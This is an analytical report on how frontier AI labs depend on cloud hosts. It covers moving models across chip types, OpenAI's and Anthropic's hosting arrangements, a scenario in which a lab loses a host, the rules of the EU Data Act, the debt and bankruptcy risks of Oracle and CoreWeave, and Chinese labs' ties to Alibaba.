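If the new host has the same chips as the old one, most of the lab's software will run with few changes. Otherwise, engineers have to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do a model's heaviest arithmetic, and work out again how to divide the model among the chips. The model's design may also suit the old chips better. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst says that the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed parts of its model for one generation of Nvidia chips, and that the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

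Engineers then have to check that the model still gives equally good answers by comparing test scores and probabilities over many requests. They can't just compare the text word for word, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks.

The lab also has to rebuild its security at the new site before sending the weights. It needs new keys, logins and monitoring, and someone should test the defenses by trying to break in. This probably takes a few weeks for a lab that has done it before.

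Some customers have to agree to the move too. EU privacy law requires a lab that handles personal data for other businesses to tell those businesses before it adds a subcontractor, such as a new host, and to give them a chance to object. Banks and government agencies often do their own reviews, which can take months.

A lab can do much of this work in parallel, so the slowest step largely determines how long the move takes. For a lab that stays with one type of chip, that step is usually finding enough chips.

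### OpenAI's timeline

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI in stages between January 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI already badly needed other suppliers in February 2025, when it had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had "run out of GPUs", as Altman put it (quoted in Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*).

Most of the dates in the table come from announcements by OpenAI and its hosts. Reuters reported when OpenAI signed with Google, and Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's use of CoreWeave from CoreWeave's accounts.

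| Host | First agreement | First known work for OpenAI | Time between them | What the host had at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | June 2024 | By July 2025, at a new site in Abilene, Texas | About 13 months | A construction site |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | By the first quarter of 2026 | At most a year | Much of the capacity still to install |
| Google | May 2025 | By July 2025 | About two months | A working cloud |
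| Amazon | November 2025 | November 2025 | Days, according to the companies | A working cloud |

Amazon and Google could start quickly because their data centers were already running. At Abilene, workers had to build the halls and connect the power before Oracle could install chips. Even Amazon planned to take until the end of 2026 to deliver everything in its first contract with OpenAI.

It took much longer for the new hosts to carry a large share of OpenAI's work. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to accounts leaked to the press and summarised by Cape Fear Advisors. Payments to Microsoft were nearly half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. They probably included Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, about $2.6 billion. Without that share, the payments were roughly $14 billion, compared with the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI reportedly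 spent on cloud computing that year. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but Azure was clearly still providing most of OpenAI's computing in the year after the Oracle agreement.

CoreWeave's role was still modest in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was almost certainly the customer that accounted for 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter. At that rate OpenAI would pay $1.6 billion a year, about a tenth of its 2025 cloud bill. Epoch AI nevertheless names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's principal hosts in 2026. CoreWeave therefore took a year or somewhat more to become a major host, and Oracle took up to two and a half years. Oracle's role should grow a lot, since it has agreed to supply about 4.5 gigawatts, according to IntuitionLabs. All of OpenAI's hosts together supplied about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

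This expansion was easier than an emergency move would be, for two reasons. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so it could put new work on new hosts and leave existing work where it was. It also had little code to rewrite, because it mostly uses Nvidia chips, which all four new hosts could supply. OpenAI tested Google's TPUs in 2025 but said it had no plans to use them at scale.

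OpenAI will soon have to do more of that rewriting. In February 2026 it announced plans to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). That is slightly more than its entire capacity two months earlier. OpenAI still expects to rely heavily on Nvidia. ABI Research reports that around the same time OpenAI committed to 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 3 for serving and 2 for training.

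### Running Claude on four kinds of chip

Anthropic has already done this work several times, because it runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and chips from both Nvidia and AMD. Its software, which its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", assigns jobs to particular chips and clouds, according to Forlini. Such software can, for example, send new requests to TPUs when Trainium machines are full, or run a job that isn't urgent on whichever chips will do it most cheaply. But it can use only chips for which engineers have already written and tested a version of Claude.

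This makes Anthropic better prepared than most labs to lose a host, but how well prepared depends on which host it loses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up 52% (range 35 to 70%) of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. When Anthropic announced a large expansion on Google's TPUs that October, it still described Amazon as its primary training partner. If Amazon had cut it off that winter, Anthropic would have had working software for other chips but far too few of them to replace the lost capacity.

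Running a model on several kinds of chip also creates more ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users that August and September.

One fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic ties each conversation to particular servers so that they can reuse earlier calculations, according to notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood on the company's software. A conversation that started on the wrong server was therefore likely to stay there, which made the fault much worse for some users than for others.

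The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. A wrong setting on Anthropic's own TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip, could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic wrote that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Corrections also had to reach each cloud separately. According to FAUN.dev's timeline, Anthropic finished the routing fix on Google's Vertex AI on September 16 and on Amazon's Bedrock on September 18, more than two weeks after the worst hour.

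These faults might also have happened to a lab with one kind of chip, and the routing error had little to do with the chips. But Anthropic knew its platforms well, held them to "strict equivalence standards", and still took weeks to find the causes. A lab that rushed its model onto unfamiliar chips after a cut-off would probably give customers worse answers for some time without realising it.

### Anthropic Direct

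Anthropic's plan to lease and equip its own sites, Anthropic Direct, should reduce its dependence on clouds owned by its competitors. It also gives a rough idea of how long it takes a lab to set up its own sites. On November 12, 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US*, 2025). Less than a year later, in its prospectus of October 26, 2026, Anthropic reported that the first facility was operating, though it must have begun looking for sites before the announcement.

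Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. Anthropic could therefore switch from TPUs to Nvidia chips without changing landlords. It can't easily do that with a cloud company that wants to fill its buildings with its own chips.

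In exchange, Anthropic commits to the buildings for longer. It leases chips from Broadcom for five years, but some of its power and data-center agreements run for 20 years. Some of these agreements require it to pay even for computing capacity it doesn't use, and to cover fuel costs without a cap.

Some of the new landlords have no AI models of their own. In August 2026 Anthropic and two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC, announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will build sites and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). The investors will own the company. The partners gave no sites, sizes or dates, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* noted, so this may not matter for some time.

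Anthropic Direct gives Anthropic more say over its machines, but the company still needs help from Google, a competitor, to pay for them. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for over a gigawatt and had discussed having Google back its rent payments, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a downturn, so guarantees from older companies such as Google and Broadcom make the debt cheaper.

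### If a lab lost a host with 30% of its capacity

Suppose a lab has 1,800 megawatts of computing capacity, slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and uses a third of it to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Anthropic's split is similar. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

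One host supplies 540 megawatts, or 30%, and does the same mix of work as the others. It shuts the lab out without notice. The example also assumes that:

- the lab has its weights, code, data and a recent checkpoint at other hosts
- its remaining chips can do either kind of work
- it planned to add 100 megawatts a month, 30 of them from the host it lost
- it always gives serving what it needs first, and demand for serving grows as planned

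| | Serving | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Falls from 600 to 420 megawatts. Up to 30% of requests fail or wait at busy times, until the lab moves 180 megawatts over from research. | Falls from 1,200 to 840 megawatts, then to 660. Any training run at the lost host stops. |
| After a month | About 630 megawatts, as planned. Some customers are still waiting to approve another host. | About 700 megawatts instead of 1,270. The stopped run has restarted if another cluster is large enough. |
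| After a year | 1,000 megawatts, as planned | 1,100 megawatts instead of 2,000 |

Serving recovers quickly because the lab can take chips from research. Anthropic has done something similar at Project Rainier, Amazon's group of Trainium data centers. Semafor reports that most of the chips there serve users, and that Anthropic trains on some of them in the evening and pauses those runs during the day. The lab would still lose some business, because customers who bought its model through the lost host's own service, such as Bedrock, would have to sign up elsewhere, and some might choose a competitor.

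Research compute stays 45% below plan for the whole year. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the pace of software progress scales with research compute to the power of 0.45. By that measure, the lab's progress would be about 24% slower, leaving it roughly three months behind after a year. This estimate leaves out the effect of having fewer chips for the final training runs. A lab that split its computing equally between serving and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would lose 60% of its research capacity.

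The result also depends heavily on where the lab trains. If the lab lost the host with the only cluster large enough for its next model, it might have to wait for a new cluster. Oracle took about 13 months to get OpenAI's first work running at Abilene. If the remaining clusters used a different kind of chip, engineers would have to adapt the training code before resuming the run, and might decide to start the run over.

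The lab could shorten this by renting idle chips, as Anthropic did at SpaceX's Colossus 1, but it would need almost two such sites, since Colossus 1 has a little over 300 megawatts. If the lab ordered new capacity on the day of the cut-off, with the lead times Anthropic describes, the first of it would arrive after the year ended. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab whose capacity arrives late must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. He thought Anthropic had "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion".

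### What the EU Data Act requires

A few months' notice would make such a move much easier. The European Union's Data Act, whose rules on changing cloud providers have applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers some of that time. A host can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running during that time. If the host can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period, and has at least another 30 days afterwards to collect its data. Hosts may charge no more than their costs for the switch until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that.

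The ban on fees hardly matters to a frontier lab. Cloud companies list prices of around five cents a gigabyte for moving large amounts of data out, so moving ten petabytes would cost about $500,000. Anthropic spent that much on computing every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026.

A lab's minimum spending commitments are a far bigger obstacle to changing hosts, and the Act leaves them largely intact. Its preamble allows fixed-term contracts with proportionate penalties for leaving early. Even if the Act covered Anthropic's contract with Amazon, Anthropic probably couldn't use it to avoid most of the $110 billion it has promised to spend.

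It may not cover that contract anyway. The rules apply to services for customers in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic presumably buy most of their computing through their American companies. The ban on fees and the duty to help the customer get comparable results at a new host also don't apply to services that a host has largely custom-built for one customer and doesn't sell widely. A dedicated cluster may well be exempt. Even without the exemption, Google would not have to rewrite a lab's TPU code for Nvidia chips.

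The Act also covers customers who choose to leave, so it gives a lab little protection if its host suspends it over an alleged security risk. No other host has to reserve chips for a lab that needs them. A small European AI company that rents a few hundred ordinary chips at list prices would probably benefit more from these rules than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

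## OpenAI, Oracle and CoreWeave: hosts built on debt

A lab can also lose a host because the host runs out of money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for data centers largely with cash from their older businesses. Oracle and CoreWeave, two of OpenAI's main hosts, have to borrow a much larger share of the money and rely on their customers' rent to repay it.

### How one lab's rent pays for a site

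A host that wants to build a large site for one lab usually gets the lab to sign a long contract first. Banks then lend against the rent the lab has promised. The host spends the loan on chips and sometimes on the building, and uses the rent to repay the loan with interest.

Suppose a site costs $40 billion, and the host borrows 80% of that, or $32 billion, at 8%. The interest alone is about $2.6 billion in the first year. AI chips lose value quickly, so lenders want their money back within a few years. If the host repays the loan in five equal yearly payments, it pays about $8 billion a year, including interest.

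Suppose the lab pays $10 billion a year in rent, and power and staff cost the host $1 billion. After debt payments, the host keeps about $1 billion. If the lab negotiates a 20% discount, the host is $1 billion short every year. If the site opens six months late and the host has already borrowed the full amount, the host owes almost $1.3 billion in interest for months when it earned nothing.

CoreWeave describes a loan of this kind in its quarterly report for March 2026. Until mid-2027, a subsidiary can borrow up to $8.5 billion for computing equipment, and it must repay the loan by March 2032. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and on nearly everything it owns. With narrow exceptions, they can't pursue the parent company for the money. The subsidiary must keep roughly three months of loan payments and running costs in reserve, and repayments can start early for a site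 that misses its delivery deadline.

This loan costs CoreWeave about 7% a year, while the oldest loan in the same series costs 15%. Lenders now seem to trust CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself. The company is planning another loan backed by customer contracts, at 7% to 7.5%, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). That is about half the yield on its junk bonds, which aren't backed by any particular contract. CoreWeave's finance chief said the parent company would not sell any more unsecured debt at yields as high as those on the bonds through 2027.

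### What Oracle and CoreWeave owe

Oracle's largest project for OpenAI is its part of Stargate, a programme of very large data centers that OpenAI and SoftBank started in 2025. Oracle's results for the quarter that ended in February 2026 give its contracted future revenue only as a total, so OpenAI's share has to come from another source. Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk* puts the OpenAI contract at about $300 billion, more than half the total. The Next Web and EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) cover Oracle's borrowing.

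| | Oracle | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | About $117 billion of bonds in a major index in June 2026; another $10 billion sold in November | $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 |
| Interest on the newest debt | 7% to 8.65% | 7% to 7.5% expected on the next loan |
| Contracted future revenue | $553 billion in February 2026 | $132.5 billion in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's share of that revenue | Probably more than half | Probably less than a fifth |
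| Sources | The Next Web; EconoTimes; Oracle; Rallies | Dina |

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so it can pay Oracle $300 billion only if it keeps growing very fast. Oracle depends on that growth too. It raised $43 billion of debt in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and The Next Web reports that Oracle has more debt in the index than any other company outside finance.

On November 20 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. It had just raised about $20 billion from new shares and notes and arranged credit from its suppliers. But the plan also depends on customers prepaying and supplying hardware, and Oracle doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends until around the start of 2028.

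CoreWeave relies less on OpenAI. In September 2025, CoreWeave said its contracts with OpenAI totaled about $22.4 billion. *Primary documents* quotes CoreWeave's annual report on one agreement, under which OpenAI will pay up to $6.5 billion through May 2031. Unless OpenAI has signed much more since, its contracts make up at most 17% of what customers have committed to pay CoreWeave. The largest customer, probably Microsoft, supplied 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the largest customer's share had fallen to 30%, according to Sean (2026) in *Customer Concentration, Explained*.

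CoreWeave's debts are still the more worrying of the two for their size. They have almost doubled since March. In the third quarter, CoreWeave owed $846 million in interest, which was 23% of its revenue and about four times its operating income. The comparison with operating income overstates the strain, because that figure is calculated after depreciation on chips CoreWeave has already bought, which uses no cash in the quarter. But CoreWeave is spending $37 billion to $39 billion this year on new equipment and buildings, so it has to keep finding lenders.

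### If the lab cannot pay

By June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to pay it only about $10.8 billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to pay its cloud hosts at least $475 billion, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic can leave some of these contracts, such as SpaceX's, but its commitments are still far larger than its customers'.

Whether the lab or its host would have more bargaining power depends mainly on why the lab ran short of money. If a competitor had taken the lab's customers, that competitor would need more chips, and the host could rent it the lab's machines. Oracle's managers say they can move capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to Rallies, so the lab could lose its machines very quickly in that case.

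If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, nobody else would pay the old price for the site. In the example above, a 20% discount would leave the host $1 billion a year short, compared with $8 billion if the site were empty, so it would do better to accept the discount. However, loans of this kind normally forbid the host to change the main contract without its lenders' consent, so the lab would in effect be negotiating with the lenders.

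US bankruptcy law would give the lab even more leverage. In Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, the lab could keep the hosting contracts it wanted and reject the others. A host generally couldn't end a contract just because the lab had filed for bankruptcy. The law also caps a landlord's claim for the rest of a rejected building lease. For a new 20-year lease, the cap is three years' rent. The lab would still have to pay for the machines it kept using and make up missed payments on the contracts it kept, so a lab with no cash would gain little from these rights.

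### If the host cannot deliver

In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that an outside developer was late in finishing some of its data centers. CoreWeave cut its planned investment for that year from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted a later schedule and kept the full value of its contract in place. The customer may have had a right to compensation or to leave, but chips were so scarce that it would have struggled to find the same capacity elsewhere.

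Oracle has a similar problem in New Mexico, at a Stargate site called Project Jupiter. Oracle's promise to lease the site helped its developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks in 2025. Local opponents fought the project, and in the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans.

In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. Peck (2026) stresses in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that the notice doesn't cancel the lease, and Oracle says the project is on schedule. But Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, and insurance against an Oracle default became more expensive that day.

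Before a site opens, the tenant seems to be in the stronger position. If Oracle delays paying rent, the developer still owes the banks, and the banks can't earn much from unfinished data centers in the desert. Johnathan Owen, a bond investor quoted by Peck, thought it sensible not to pay rent on a building that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI, at the end of this chain, can mostly only wait or look for chips elsewhere.

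Customers have also started to finance their hosts directly. Oracle wrote that for most of its newest large AI contracts, customers pay in advance so Oracle can buy chips, or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Global Data Center Hub (2026) argues in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that customers are now among CoreWeave's key lenders.

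A lab should much prefer supplying its own chips to paying the host in advance. If the host goes bankrupt, the lab can normally reclaim equipment it owns, but a prepayment usually leaves it with only a claim for a refund, behind the lenders with first claim on the machines. A large prepayment also makes it costly to leave a host that is running late.

### If the host goes bankrupt

A host's bankruptcy filing might change little at first. It automatically stops lenders from seizing the host's property without the court's permission, and the host would normally keep its data centers running because the rent is its lenders' best hope of being repaid.

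Core Scientific, which hosted bitcoin-mining machines and now provides data centers to CoreWeave, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2022. It kept operating until it emerged in January 2024. But it gave a lender more than 27,000 of its own mining machines to settle a debt. It also switched off about 37,000 machines that belonged to a customer, the bankrupt crypto lender Celsius, after a dispute over power bills.

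The lenders behind CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan could seize the subsidiary's machines and sell them. They would probably prefer to take its shares, which would give them a working business with contracts and a paying tenant, but they would then need someone to run it. The lab might keep the use of all its chips while a company it never chose ran the machines that hold its weights.

CoreWeave runs its existing data centers in leased buildings, so lenders that seized its chips would have no right to the electricity and would also need the landlords' cooperation to keep the chips running. CoreWeave warns that a building's owner could go bankrupt, end the contract or shut the facility, and that CoreWeave doesn't always control the backup generators. At the end of March, it had signed another $40.7 billion of leases, mostly for data centers and offices, that had not yet begun.

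US bankruptcy law sets no general notice period for the customers of a failing host. A host that wants to drop an unprofitable hosting contract must ask the court, and the lab can object. This process typically takes a few weeks. If the court approves, the lab gets a claim for damages that it may never collect in full. A lab that leases the building itself is safer, because a tenant can usually stay for the rest of the lease term even if the bankrupt landlord rejects the lease. The landlord could still stop providing services, and the lab would then have to arrange and pay for them itself, with a deduction from its rent. Anthropic would have this protection only at the buildings it leases directly.

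It would be much worse for a lab if its host closed down. Nirvanix, an American cloud storage company, told its customers in September 2013 that they had about two weeks to retrieve their data. It filed for bankruptcy on October 1 and gave them until the middle of the month. A lab could easily copy its weights out in that time, but it might have to leave some training data behind, because every other customer would be using the network too. Two weeks would also be far too little time to replace the chips.

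A lender that seizes a host's machines gets the drives and any weights stored on them, but no right to use those weights, because they belong to the lab and the host can't pledge them. If the host defaults and hasn't yet filed for bankruptcy, US commercial law lets the lender take the pledged equipment or disable it in place without going to court, provided it does so peacefully. The lab might lose access to the machines before it has erased anything.

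Nobody could read the weights on those drives if the lab had encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere. A bank would have little use for a frontier model, but a buyer of the machines might have more, particularly if it was another AI company. A lab would therefore want the lenders' written promise that it could wipe the drives before any sale, because they would otherwise have no obligation to let it.

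### Suppliers that lend to Anthropic

Anthropic's suppliers have also taken on some of the risk that it can't pay. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. Under an agreement effective March 31, 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. A week later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would get several gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027.

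Broadcom never gives Anthropic any cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used notes to pay $1 billion of rent and left the debt for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%, and at that rate Anthropic would owe about $1.9 billion.

The higher rate is bad for Anthropic, but it also suggests that a breach doesn't immediately stop Anthropic from using the notes, since otherwise the agreement would not need a rate for notes issued during one. Anthropic could therefore miss some of its obligations and still cover the rent for a while, at a high price, which few landlords would let an ordinary tenant do.

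Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic cash, but with more conditions. Zinner summarises the main terms:

| | Further money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $20 billion through December 2030; up to $10 billion less if Google buys shares alongside the public offering | Revenue targets for the previous 12 months, and conditions under certain computing agreements with other companies |
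| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity under Anthropic's agreements with Amazon |

Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's revenue targets so far. But if its revenue fell short, Google could defer the money just when Anthropic needed it to pay its hosts. Amazon's condition is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted the milestones. If they depend on how many chips Amazon delivers, a late delivery would also delay the money.

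Amazon also has an unusual way to recover its older loans to Anthropic, which total $6.2 billion. When they fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud and presumably passes on part of the proceeds, so it may be able to collect from a struggling Anthropic before other creditors are paid.

### Whether mutual dependence protects the lab

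Cape Fear Advisors calculated the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments as a percentage of each supplier's revenue. The percentages overstate how much the fastest-growing suppliers will depend on Anthropic, since those companies will also sell more to others. The SpaceX figure also assumes that neither side uses its right to leave early.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
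|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale, a young specialised compute provider, could hardly afford to cut Anthropic off. Amazon could easily absorb the lost rent, though it would damage its own investment in Anthropic. Debt is a further deterrent, because a host that shut out its main tenant without good reason would soon miss its loan payments and would probably break the terms of the loan as well. Its lenders would then have good reason to side with the lab. In this respect, CoreWeave's debt makes it a safer host for OpenAI than a rich company would be. CoreWeave also has no frontier model of its own, so it has less to gain from OpenAI's troubles.

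This protection depends on the lab paying its rent and the host paying its lenders. Once a host is in trouble, lenders and landlords gain influence over what happens to the site. Lenders on large projects often require the customer to give them time to fix the host's failures before ending the contract, so a lab may not be free to leave a failing host. At Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, for example, Google, which trains a competing model, could replace Fluidstack as the building's tenant if Fluidstack failed.

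A lab can also suffer if another lab fails to pay its debts. CoreWeave hosts both OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave might not have enough money to keep building sites for Anthropic, and banks would probably charge similar hosts more for their next loans. Anthropic can't escape this risk by spreading its work over many hosts, because several of them borrow from the same lenders on the same expectation that AI revenue will keep rising.

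So far, the financial problems look more likely than a deliberate cut-off at hosts like Oracle and CoreWeave. Neither company is known to have threatened a lab, but both have already had problems at some of their sites. A lab that fell behind its rivals would be more likely to lose its machines, and its hosts would probably offer them to the leader. If the leader were far ahead, it could probably pay its rent, and lenders would compete to finance its next site.

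## Chinese labs and the clouds of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

Alibaba's interests in Chinese AI labs are much like Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. It runs labs' models, owns shares in the labs and sells a competing family of models, Qwen. Tencent and Baidu also combine a large cloud with their own models, Hunyuan and Ernie. But many Chinese labs publish the weights of their main models, so a host gains much less from reading them. US export controls make AI chips scarce in China, so losing its machines would hurt a lab more. The Chinese state also owns some of the clouds and has considerable influence over the rest.

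| Lab | Main supplier of computing | Supplier's stake in the lab | Does the supplier make rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (Kimi models) | Probably Alibaba | About 36% in March 2024, probably less now | Yes |
| MiniMax | Probably Alibaba, since 2025 | 11.36% in August 2026 | Yes |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM models) | Several, not named | Unclear | Unclear |
| StepFun | Unclear; Tencent is a shareholder | Unclear | Unclear |
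| DeepSeek | Its own cluster, at least until 2025 | None | Not applicable |

### Alibaba's investment in Moonshot

Moonshot rents about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, and these chips provide a key part of the computing power behind Kimi, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg report summarised by Reuters. That is a small number by American standards, since Anthropic was renting about 325,000 chips from SpaceX by June. Bloomberg's sources also said that Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. It isn't public whether a contract requires them to.

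By the end of March 2024, Alibaba had invested about $800 million in Moonshot for a stake of about 36%, held as preferred stock, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* (2024). Part of that investment may have been cloud credits instead of cash. Futu News' *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China* reported that Alibaba was offering start-ups such credits in place of conventional funding, and gave the Moonshot deal as an example. Coverage of Alibaba's annual report, such as Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot*, doesn't divide the total into cash and credit. The reports of credit are believable, particularly given what Alibaba expects of its portfolio companies, but the amount of credit is uncertain.

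Cloud credit ties a lab to its host more closely than cash does. Suppose a host buys $800 million of a lab's shares, half with cash and half with credit. The lab can spend the $400 million in cash anywhere, but it can use the credit only on the host's cloud. If the lab moves elsewhere, it loses any unused credit. If the host cuts it off, the lab loses access to the host's machines and possibly part of the money it raised.

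Alibaba also led a funding round in MiniMax around that time, according to Fortune (2024). Futu News describes these investments as an attempt to repeat Microsoft's success with OpenAI. Alibaba isn't known to have a licence like Microsoft's, but it needs one less when a lab publishes its weights.

Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said the company's cloud hosted half of China's generative AI companies, according to Gulf News. That doesn't mean it hosted half of their work, since a company with one small account would count too.

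### MiniMax's contract with Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because the exchange there requires companies to disclose their dealings with large shareholders, much more is public about MiniMax's hosting contract than about Moonshot's.

Before MiniMax's listing, Alibaba owned 13.66% of the company and had appointed the head of its own strategic investment department to MiniMax's board. Amazon and Google, by contrast, hold only non-voting stock in Anthropic. A director normally sees a company's budgets and plans, so Alibaba can probably learn more about MiniMax through the board seat than by running the machines MiniMax uses.

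The two companies also buy from each other, as figures in MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) show:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's purchases of cloud services from Alibaba | $3.1 million | $10.0 million | $75.9 million | $75.6 million |
| Alibaba's purchases of access to MiniMax's models | $0.04 million | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |

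Alibaba was a minor supplier to MiniMax until 2025. In 2024 it accounted for only about 4% of MiniMax's purchases, while MiniMax bought $72.8 million of goods and services from its largest supplier, which it did not name. In the first nine months of 2025 Alibaba's share was about 25%, or $58.3 million. MiniMax reported only $54.9 million for its largest supplier in that period. The two figures are inconsistent if they measure the same thing, but MiniMax may have treated taxes differently in each. Alibaba was almost certainly its largest supplier or close to it.

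MiniMax wrote that it compared several cloud companies and chose to buy more from Alibaba because of its prices, technical compatibility and reliability. So a Chinese lab could greatly expand its use of a host within about a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI did with CoreWeave. MiniMax's total purchases were growing, so it may, like OpenAI, have added a host without leaving the old one.

The contract runs to the end of 2028. In August 2026 the companies agreed to raise the cap on MiniMax's spending under it from $115 million to $300 million for 2026 and from $135 million to $500 million for 2028. Shareholders independent of Alibaba had to approve the change. MiniMax has disclosed no minimum payment, whereas Anthropic has promised minimums to its main hosts, so MiniMax can probably leave much more cheaply than Anthropic could.

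But the disclosed terms don't guarantee MiniMax any particular number of chips either, and the price follows Alibaba's standard rates, which Alibaba can change. This is a better deal for a lab than a minimum commitment when chips are plentiful, but it could be worse in a shortage, because the host can raise its rates or serve other customers first without breaking its contract.

MiniMax cannot realistically do without hosts. It trains its models on other companies' clusters, and it reported that cloud services for training cost 266.5% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Serving its models cost at least another 69%. It therefore paid hosts more than three times what it earned from customers and relied on investors for the rest.

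MiniMax has alternatives to Alibaba. Huawei's cloud began supplying computing power for MiniMax's M3 model in June 2026, using Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *Huawei Cloud Completes Adaptation for MiniMax's Latest M3 Model* (2026). MiniMax's engineers have also written software that schedules work across several clusters.

Alibaba also competes with MiniMax for customers. Sacra's *MiniMax disadvantaged by cloud bundling* explains that a business can get Qwen, computing power and security controls from Alibaba in one package, and that Tencent offers something similar with Hunyuan. A host could weaken a lab by making its own package cheaper, without touching the lab's machines.

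### Zhipu, StepFun and the other clouds

Zhipu also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it appears to depend less on any one supplier. According to Zhipu AI, its largest supplier accounted for 13.4% of its purchases in the first half of 2025, down from 33.1% in 2022, and the five largest together accounted for 50.2%. The summary of its listing document doesn't name these suppliers, and some may not be hosts, because Zhipu also buys hardware, data services and marketing. Alibaba has invested in Zhipu, but that doesn't establish whose machines Zhipu uses. Zhipu lists its reliance on other companies' computing power among its main risks.

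In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 84.8% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own infrastructure. No cloud company could have switched all of those models off at once. Zhipu's research was more exposed to a cloud cutoff because it needed large clusters. The company spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, more than eight times its revenue.

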